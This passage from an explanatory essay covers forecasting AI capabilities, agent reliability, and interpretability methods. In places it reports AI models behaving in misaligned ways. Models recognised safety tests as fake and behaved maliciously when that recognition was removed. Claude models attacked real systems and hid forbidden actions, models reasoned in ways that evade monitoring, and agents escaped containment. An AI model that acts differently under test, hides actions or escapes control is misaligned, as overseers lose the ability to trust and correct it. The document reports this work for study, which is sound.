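The forecasts require care even for ordinary language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) led developers to increase parameters much faster than training text, but the 2022 work found that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that several early models were therefore trained on too little text. They trace much of the later trouble with scaling laws to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no law when they tried only 4 or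 16 combinations of settings for each size of small model, but they got an accurate one with 256, even though their smallest models had only 4 million parameters. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

### From the loss to particular tasks

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns arithmetic might raise the probability it gives to those answers from 1% to 90%, which cuts its loss on them from 4.6 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by only 0.00045. Nobody could tell from the fall from 2.13 to 1.91 whether the model had learned arithmetic.

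Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a model's score on a task can be forecast from its loss. They re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on one set of common-sense questions improved steadily in one project but irregularly in another, which offered fewer possible answers to each question.

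This reanalysis covers only two projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better methods may make more tasks predictable. More encouragingly, Lourie and colleagues reported in 2026 that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore expect a cheaper model to be about as capable as an older one with the same loss. But this doesn't help predict a model's capabilities at a loss that no model has reached before, which is the usual situation when a company trains a new frontier model.

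### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described some abilities of language models as "emergent", meaning that larger models had them, smaller models lacked them, and they could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell repeat a well-known example in which models add three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

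Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 20% of the time, it gets 0.2³ = 0.8% of the answers right. At 43% per digit it gets 8% of them right, and at 93% it gets 80%. A steady improvement in per-digit accuracy from 20% to 43% to 93% would therefore produce the sudden jump in the example. Schaeffer's group found that several other jumps also became gradual under a finer measure, though later studies have questioned how general this is.

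The reply makes the change less mysterious but doesn't fully solve the practical problem. People who use a model for addition need the whole answer to be right, so the model's usefulness to them does change suddenly. A developer who counted correct digits might have seen the change coming, but would first have had to think of testing addition and of measuring it that way.

Mitchell and her co-authors object to how both sides use the word "emergent". In physics and biology, they argue, a system has emergent properties when a new, much shorter description becomes good enough to predict what it does. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics, and people can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and mass without following each molecule. The particles that explained the cellular automaton in Mitchell's early work are another such description. A jump in a score is neither necessary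 nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until its author writes the last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent.

Their definition of emergence requires evidence of some reorganisation inside the network, so behaviour alone cannot establish that a language model has an emergent ability. They discuss OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Such a picture would be the kind of shorter description their definition requires, but another study concluded that the network had learned a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

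Krakauer and colleagues' definition helps to decide what would count as an explanation. It is less useful for deciding whether anyone can predict the next model's abilities, because a developer could forecast a score from past scores without finding any new internal organisation. They admit that no theory predicts which tasks models will manage simply by getting larger and which require a change in their internal structure.

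### Predicting success on a single question

Once a model exists, people can test it and try to predict its next answer from its past ones. The obvious approach is to assume it will fail on the questions people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models from 2020 to 2023. They asked about addition, anagrams, geography, science and the reformatting of information, phrased each kind of question in 15 ways, and rated difficulty by how likely people thought they were to fail.

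How hard people found a question was a useful guide to a model's accuracy, which fell as questions got harder. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be trusted completely. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on the harder questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Earlier models often produced something that was obviously not an answer. Later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead, and volunteers who checked the models' work often accepted these errors.

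The title overstates the result a little, because the later models also gave more correct answers and depended less on the exact wording. The study is also dated, because it left out models that use tools such as calculators or reason at length before answering. It remains good evidence that average accuracy can rise without giving users a range of tasks on which they can safely rely on the model.

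A team with many of the same members then looked for a better guide than how hard people find a question. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences it needs, and how unusual it is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The team then gave the questions to 15 models and calculated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

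One of the smaller DeepSeek models had abilities of 4.5 on the scale for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 on the scale for logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, demands levels of only 2 and 1, and the model got 90.5% of them right. A typical problem from the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands about 4 or 5, and the model got 13.3% right. It did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, than on the easier olympiad problems, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. The scales can account for this because they also cover scientific knowledge, and GPQA demands a lot of it.

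To turn the ratings into predictions, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each model. The program took a question's demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess, and returned the probability that the model would answer correctly. They scored the program by AUROC, which is measured over pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the proportion of pairs in which the program gave the first question the higher probability. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

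The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it had not seen. Its probabilities were close to the actual success rates, off by an average of 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. A much larger program, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

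The scales do predict behaviour without knowledge of the mechanism, which counts against part of what Mitchell writes about jagged intelligence in The Yale Review. They show that some of the jaggedness comes from grouping questions by the wrong features. A model's failures on questions labelled "reasoning" will seem bizarre to someone who expects it to do equally well on all of them, but may seem ordinary once that person looks at the knowledge each question requires.

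But the fall from 0.84 to 0.75 matters, because putting a model to a new use is a bigger change than testing it on a new benchmark. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that the fall was mostly between 0.05 and 0.11 for models that reason at length and only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, reasons at length, as almost all frontier models now do. The researchers blame a shortage of very hard questions and of questions with unusual combinations of demands. They could collect more of both, but they have not yet shown that this would be enough.

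### Whether agents have become more reliable

An agent is an AI model that acts through software, for example by browsing websites or changing a customer's booking. Its mistakes can be harder to undo than a wrong answer in a chat. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after 24 others were dropped for errors in their answer keys or instructions. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made some tools fail on purpose.

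One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, shows why accuracy is not enough. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, its consistency is 1 on every task. If the other succeeds on four attempts out of five at every task, its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An operator can learn which 20 tasks the first agent fails and give them to somebody else, but can't do this with the second agent because it sometimes fails at every task.

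The second agent's inconsistency has one advantage. If its attempts are independent, the operator can run it five times and take the majority answer, which will be right 94% of the time. This helps when the agent is looking up a fact, but not when it has already acted, for example by refunding the wrong customer.

Over the 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents still often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions, although they coped well with broken tools. Newer models broke the customer-service rules less often, and the confidence they stated after finishing a task matched their success rate better overall. But on the research tasks, their stated confidence had not become noticeably better at separating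 successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it was worse. If an agent states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them, its confidence is accurate on average but does not help users find the failures.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and developers have released stronger models since. The overall reliability score also depends on how the researchers combined their measures. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will automatically be reliable. They accept it for an agent that never fails, but agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Until they get there, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how safely people can use them.

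A smaller study, *Beyond accuracy* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several were almost perfect whenever they completed the work but failed completely on at least one run. A benchmark that ran each model once could have ranked them among the best.

### Two models and 1,000 cases

A less accurate model can be more useful if people can predict where it will make errors. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases to decide. Model A makes 50 errors, and nobody can tell beforehand where they will be. Model B makes 100, but 90 of them fall within 120 cases that staff can recognise in advance and decide themselves, so the model makes only 10 errors in the 880 cases left to it.

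| Arrangement | Cases the model decides | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| A decides everything | 1,000 | 50 |
| A, with 120 random cases sent to people | 880 | about 44 |
| B decides everything | 1,000 | 100 |
| B, with the 120 recognisable cases sent to people | 880 | 10 |

If people decide their 120 cases perfectly, the organisation makes 10 errors with B and 50 with A alone, even though A makes half as many errors as B when neither has human help. B still gives fewer errors in total as long as people get fewer than 40 of the 120 wrong. A stricter comparison has people decide 120 of A's cases too, chosen at random. People may make more errors on B's 120, since cases that are hard for B may also be hard for them, but B still gives fewer errors in total as long as the difference is less than 34.

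People should decide these cases themselves rather than just approve B's answers, because the volunteers in the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues let many errors through. Using B instead of A alone avoids 40 errors but requires 120 human decisions, which cost money. If people decide perfectly and all errors are equally serious, B is worth using when an error costs more than three of those decisions. A is the better choice when nobody is available to help or there is no time to ask, as when a car has to brake.

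The example favours B because finding 90 of 100 errors in 120 cases takes very good prediction. The organisation might instead rank B's cases using a program like the one in the general-scales study and send the 120 riskiest to people. If the program's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.84 those 120 cases would include only about 50 of the 100 errors. The other 50 would remain, making B no better than A. At 0.75, the figure for new benchmarks, the 120 cases would include about 36 errors, and B would be worse than A. An organisation that wants to rely on B therefore has to find a better warning sign for its own cases or have people decide more of them.

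### When the conditions of use change

A hospital that reads thousands of similar scans each month can probably learn which kinds of scan its model tends to get wrong, without knowing anything about the weights. It can record the outcomes, look for what the errors have in common, and test its rule for recognising error-prone scans on the next month's scans before relying on it. Where there are plenty of similar cases and reliable feedback, predictions based on a model's past results can support a sensible decision about where to use it.

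The difficulty comes when next month's cases are different. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and B still makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but only 45 of them now fall within the 120 cases that staff recognise. B then makes 55 errors in the cases it decides alone, which makes it worse than A was. Its overall accuracy has not changed, so a monthly accuracy report would give no warning.

The hospital could protect itself by having someone check a random sample of the cases that B decides alone. The error rate among those cases has risen from about 1% to 6%, and a sample of 50 would contain no errors only about 4% of the time. This check is effective and takes little effort, but it finds the problem after patients have received wrong results. The hospital would also have to notice changes it did not make, such as an update by the model's supplier.

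It would be better to recognise unfamiliar cases before the model decides them. Some are obvious, such as scans from a new machine. But Nguyen points out that there is no generally reliable test of whether an input is too different from the training data for past results to apply. The differences a person notices may not be the ones that strongly affect the network's output.

Testing under altered conditions helps, as it did when longer rows exposed the cellular automaton's shortcut, but people can only test changes they think of. Knowing the mechanism could suggest which changes might cause errors. A hospital that knew its model relied on rulers in photographs would expect errors on pictures without rulers before any occurred. Behavioural tests can confirm such a suspicion, and sometimes they prompt it.

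## Whether research on the inside of models has kept pace

Knowing how a model works could help people foresee failures that no test has yet produced, but only if researchers can work this out while the model is still in use. In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in a Science editorial that the window for understanding AI is narrowing. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports two of their reasons: AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and models are learning more about people, including their fears and their need to belong, while people understand less about the models. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026) reports a third, that systems built to win approval may gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism. Horvitz and West call for sustained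 efforts to keep AI intelligible, warning that people could otherwise end up relying on AI that they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

In his 2025 essay, Dario Amodei described a race between interpretability and capability. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his claim that people's ignorance of how their own AI creations work is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He didn't think anyone could stop AI development, but he wanted companies, universities and governments to put much more effort into interpretability so that it would mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

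### Finding features

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input. Early researchers found that some neurons seemed to represent several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each one as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns overlap.

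For example, a network could use two neurons to represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, with strength 2, the neurons' activations are (2, 0). Someone who knows the directions can tell that A is present, because the activations point along A and away from B and C. If A and B are both present with strength 2, the activations are about (1, 1.73), and a simple measurement along each direction gives 1 for A and 1 for B, half their true strengths. The scheme works well as long as few concepts are present at once.

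In a real network nobody knows the directions, and researchers have tried to find them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x is the list of activations from one layer, and f gives the strength of each dictionary entry, or feature. Most entries in f should be zero. x̂ is the rebuilt list, and training adjusts W, b, V and c. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises using many features. The second part is necessary because the same activations have many exact descriptions. In the example above, (2, 0) is 2 of A, but also 3 of A plus 1 each of B and C. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours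 the first.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder estimates the strength of A as 1.9 instead of 2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about which features are present from the estimate of how strong they are. After training, researchers look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

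A feature with a convincing name may still not be one the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Reconstructing the activations well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. The artificial data may have been harder to separate into features than a real network's activations, but researchers can't check this directly because they don't know a real network's true features.

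### A simpler method wins

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simpler method that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to prompts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. The probes did better than the sparse autoencoders and needed little computation, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

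Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for tasks on which sparse autoencoders should have had an advantage, such as spotting misleading patterns in data, but they could match the results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising results fooled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

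These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors. They are weaker evidence against using them for discovery, because a probe can detect only something that a person has already thought of and found examples of. A hospital can train a probe for rulers if it suspects that its model relies on them, but without a suspicion it would need a method that suggests what to test for.

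### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a circuit-tracing method on an 18-layer language model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

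The researchers first build a replacement model, in which more readable components, called features, imitate parts of the original network. It had about 30 million features, according to the reading notes in *Paper of the Day*. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the features active at each layer and position, and the possible next words. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by its direct effect on the second. For example, if a "Texas" feature receives a total input of 5, the graph might attribute 3 to "Dallas", 1 to "state" and 1 to an error term for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce.

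One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". The main path in the graph had three steps:

1. The words of the prompt activated features for "Dallas", "state" and "capital".
2. The "Dallas" features, helped by "state", activated features for Texas. Separately, "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
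3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together raised the probability of "Austin".

There was also a direct arrow from "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin", so the model seems to have combined reasoning through Texas with a simple association between the two cities.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing activations inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features weakened, but the name-a-capital features hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would not be expected to do this. The experiment resembles Pfungst's with Clever Hans, except that Pfungst could change only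 what the horse saw.

An intervention like this shows that a path can control the answer, but not that the path explains all of the model's normal behaviour. Artificially strong activations may also put a network into a state that no real prompt would produce. Each intervention requires another run of the model, so testing many paths takes a lot of compute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to estimate the effects of many changes at once from gradients. Researchers can then run real interventions only on the few paths that look important.

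The same research supports the warning by Mitchell and Cho that a model's explanation may not match its method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the total and another to find the last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* also describes a case in which the model settled on the number a calculation should reach and then worked out steps that led to it.

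According to Seven Mental's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a summary of the paper, the method gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. The researchers chose those prompts, so this does not mean they could explain 25% of everything the model does. Even the successful graphs left out much of the computation. They also did not explain how the model selected which earlier words to attend to at each step, which may be the most interesting part of a longer piece of reasoning. According to the Anthropic post, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. An agent that works for a day can produce many thousands of words.

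In their 2025 list of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues include more basic difficulties, such as the lack of an agreed definition of a feature and of reliable ways to check a proposed explanation. They also cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a version produced by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then did only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation, so the autoencoder had missed much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors.

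### Reading what a model does not write

The strongest results of 2026 come from methods that aim to reveal what a model is representing at a given moment, without giving a full account of how it computes an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for that layer. They apply it to a set of activations h:

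lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

J turns the activations into an estimate of their effect on the final layer. The norm operation rescales the result, W (the model's own table) converts it into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done".

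In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before. This is a better reason to look inside models than the Dallas example. The model's good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, so a developer who watched only its behaviour would have seen it pass and might have released it.

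The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it can't read most of the model's features. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Circuits Updates* about a version that averages more selectively and picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Another of Anthropic's 2026 methods, natural language autoencoders, turns activations into sentences. Karanjkar's *Anthropic NLAs* reports that on 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, these sentences indicated that Claude recognized it was being tested, although Claude never mentioned it. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. But Glitchwire's *Anthropic's Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts for the First Time* notes the company's warning that the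 sentences may not faithfully describe the activations. Training rewards accuracy, but a fluent sentence can still contain a claim that the activations do not support.

### Whether the tangle was ever there

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its most famous evidence, which he had helped to produce. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), he now argues that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both. He also found that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

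Cammarata's figures for a language model, Qwen3-32B, are more surprising. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable. He calls the new audits preliminary, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researchers ignore.

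*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports him with evidence that neurons are sparse and predictable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. That is impressive, but small changes in loss can matter. Under the 2022 scaling law, a 2.9% increase from a loss of 1.91 is about the effect of halving both the parameters and the text, which would take roughly a quarter of the computation. Some of the model's ability may therefore depend on the weak activations. According to the same post, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on models with secret designs.

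Other researchers were unconvinced. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

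The figures of 90% and 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because one concerns what single neurons do and the other concerns how the whole model works. Crutchfield and colleagues could read all 128 entries of their cellular automaton's table, but they couldn't explain the automaton's method until they found the moving particles. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to skip the difficult work of untangling neurons, but they still have to find out how the neurons combine.

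### Less ambitious goals

Some researchers doubt that a large network has an explanation short enough for a person to use. Whether it does depends largely on the behaviour being explained. The network that learned clock arithmetic used one compact method, but no short rule generates the capitals of the world's countries, so the best explanation of what a model has learned about them may be a list. The way a model classifies emails as rude might consist of thousands of small rules with exceptions, and a person could read each one but not keep them all in mind.

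Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to find solutions that physicists cannot understand, and calls this unacceptable. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he still thinks new tools could break such solutions into manageable parts. The article also describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had understood some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. People can evidently learn something from a network without first reverse-engineering it.

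The companies with the best access to frontier models have moved away from trying to explain them completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving particular problems and measuring whether its methods helped. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends tasks whose results can be tested on today's models. For example, a team might plant a fault in a model and see whether colleagues can find it.

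A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. If a model adds a security hole to a program, they have to determine whether it misunderstood the task or was pursuing its own aim, because the remedies differ.

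Jack Lindsey's other main reason, which is more worrying, is that people can learn less about newer models without interpretability research. Developers often supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, which is easy and doesn't require such research. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. People could therefore come to understand new models less well than old ones even while interpretability improves.

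These changes weaken Amodei's hope that the most ambitious version of the research would win the race, but they do not show that complete explanations are impossible. Both companies have urgent problems, and a team that can help this year has good reason to postpone a project that might take ten years. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027 is compatible with practical, partial methods, but Lindsey's account of recent incidents suggests that the goal is still some way off.

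### Using AI to interpret AI

If people need hours to understand the circuit behind one short answer, an obvious solution is to have AI models do it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates one of the slowest steps, naming the features in a graph. *ADAG* (2026) describes whole graphs automatically, and Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Fast AI progress, usually given as the cause of the lag, could therefore also help reduce it.

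Researchers can test an AI-written description of a neuron, so they do not need to trust the AI that wrote it. Tigges and colleagues' tests include detection, in which a model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the neuron, and simulation, in which it predicts how strongly the neuron will respond. In a third test, a model writes new text that should activate the neuron.

The choice of passages matters as much here as the choice of questions did for Clever Hans. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". The description "home repairs" might do well when tested on ordinary web pages, where the topic and the phrase often occur together. A tester could expose the error with "iy" in an unrelated word, or with an article about plumbing that never uses the phrase.

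Even if an AI labels single features accurately, its account of a whole circuit may be wrong. If it labels each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label every feature in a 20-feature graph correctly only 36% of the time. Researchers can intervene on the few features that matter most, as they did with Texas, but claims about an entire model are much harder to check. No quick experiment can confirm that a model has no hidden aim. Researchers can test an AI investigator on models with planted aims, as Anthropic did with its lens. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared when Anthropic applied the lens to a model trained towards writing malicious code. But a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, and an investigator similar to the model it examines may share its blind spots.

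### How to measure a lag

The simplest measure would be the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, but the available figures count very different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts on which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Researchers chose the prompts, and the graphs were incomplete |
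| About 71% | Variation in activations that sparse autoencoders reproduced, in Korznikov and colleagues' test | Most of the designs found under 10% of the true features |
| About 90% | Neurons with one main job, in Cammarata's audit | It does not cover how neurons combine |
| Under 0.01% | The understood share of the best models' workings, in Hilton's estimate | There is no agreed unit for "workings" |

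Researchers could measure understanding better by replacing part of a model with the proposed explanation and seeing how much performance falls. The GPT-4 experiment did something close to this, and researchers could convert its result into a lag in years. If the best models' training computation grows fourfold a year, a version of a model that performs as if it had been trained with 10% of the computation is about 1.7 years behind. Repeating the test on each new model would show whether the lag grows. But a 16-million-entry dictionary is hardly an explanation, so the test measures how much of the model researchers have put into readable form, which is more than they understand.

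For safety, it may be more useful to count the problems that interpretability finds before release and that ordinary testing would have missed. A company could estimate this number by giving one team access to the model's internals and another team only its outputs. The overlap between their findings also helps estimate how many problems both teams missed. If one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number will be higher if the teams tend to miss the same things. According to Newsroom America, groups of agents from leading companies escaped containment in the summer of 2026, often without the companies' knowledge, so some problems were clearly missed.

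The time from a model's release to an account of how it works is easier to measure, but it depends on how much the account has to explain. Anthropic examined models with natural language autoencoders before releasing them. Its study of selected circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku came five months after the model's release, and its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Jacobian lens came about nine months after, by which time the company had released stronger models. Cammarata calls his improved InceptionV1 the first substantial network that he feels he mostly understands. That came twelve years after the original InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, and the network only classifies images. Nobody has yet produced a comparable account of a frontier language model.

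## Whether an interpretable model must be a less capable one

Developers could build models that people can read from the start, rather than wait for researchers to explain a finished network, but many people expect such models to be less capable. If they are, a hospital or bank that insists on a readable model accepts extra mistakes in exchange for understanding it. The number of extra mistakes depends heavily on the kind of data and on how much of the model has to be readable.

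### The DARPA chart

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for work on explainable AI. Its programme manager, David Gunning, summed up the problem in a chart, which the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reproduces. The chart shows deep networks as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as easy to explain but less accurate.

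Rudin (2018) pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart had no data behind it. Its axes had no units, and nobody had produced it by running the methods on the same problem. She also doubted that a fair comparison would produce such a curve. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 might produce one, but the difference would partly reflect 34 years of progress.

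A trade-off could still exist even though DARPA had not measured it. To define it, let F be all the models a developer could use, G the readable ones among them, and L the average loss on new cases. Then:

cost of interpretability = (lowest L in G) − (lowest L in F)

If the best readable model is wrong 12% of the time and the best model of any kind is wrong 10% of the time, requiring a readable model adds 2 percentage points to the error rate. This difference can be zero but not negative, because the best model of any kind is chosen from a set that includes the readable ones. It also depends on what counts as readable. A developer who accepts a list of 200 rules instead of three may get a smaller difference, but fewer people will be able to follow the list. The difference doesn't include the work and computing power needed to find the best readable model, which can be considerable.

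Rudin argued that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy on structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments). She wrote that deep networks often do no better on such tables than short rule lists or simple formulas once someone has prepared the data properly.

One of Cynthia Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained much more by reading its models and correcting the data. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she recalls that the power company asked why one model depended on the number of neutral cables, which should not have mattered. The question led the team to a flaw in the database.

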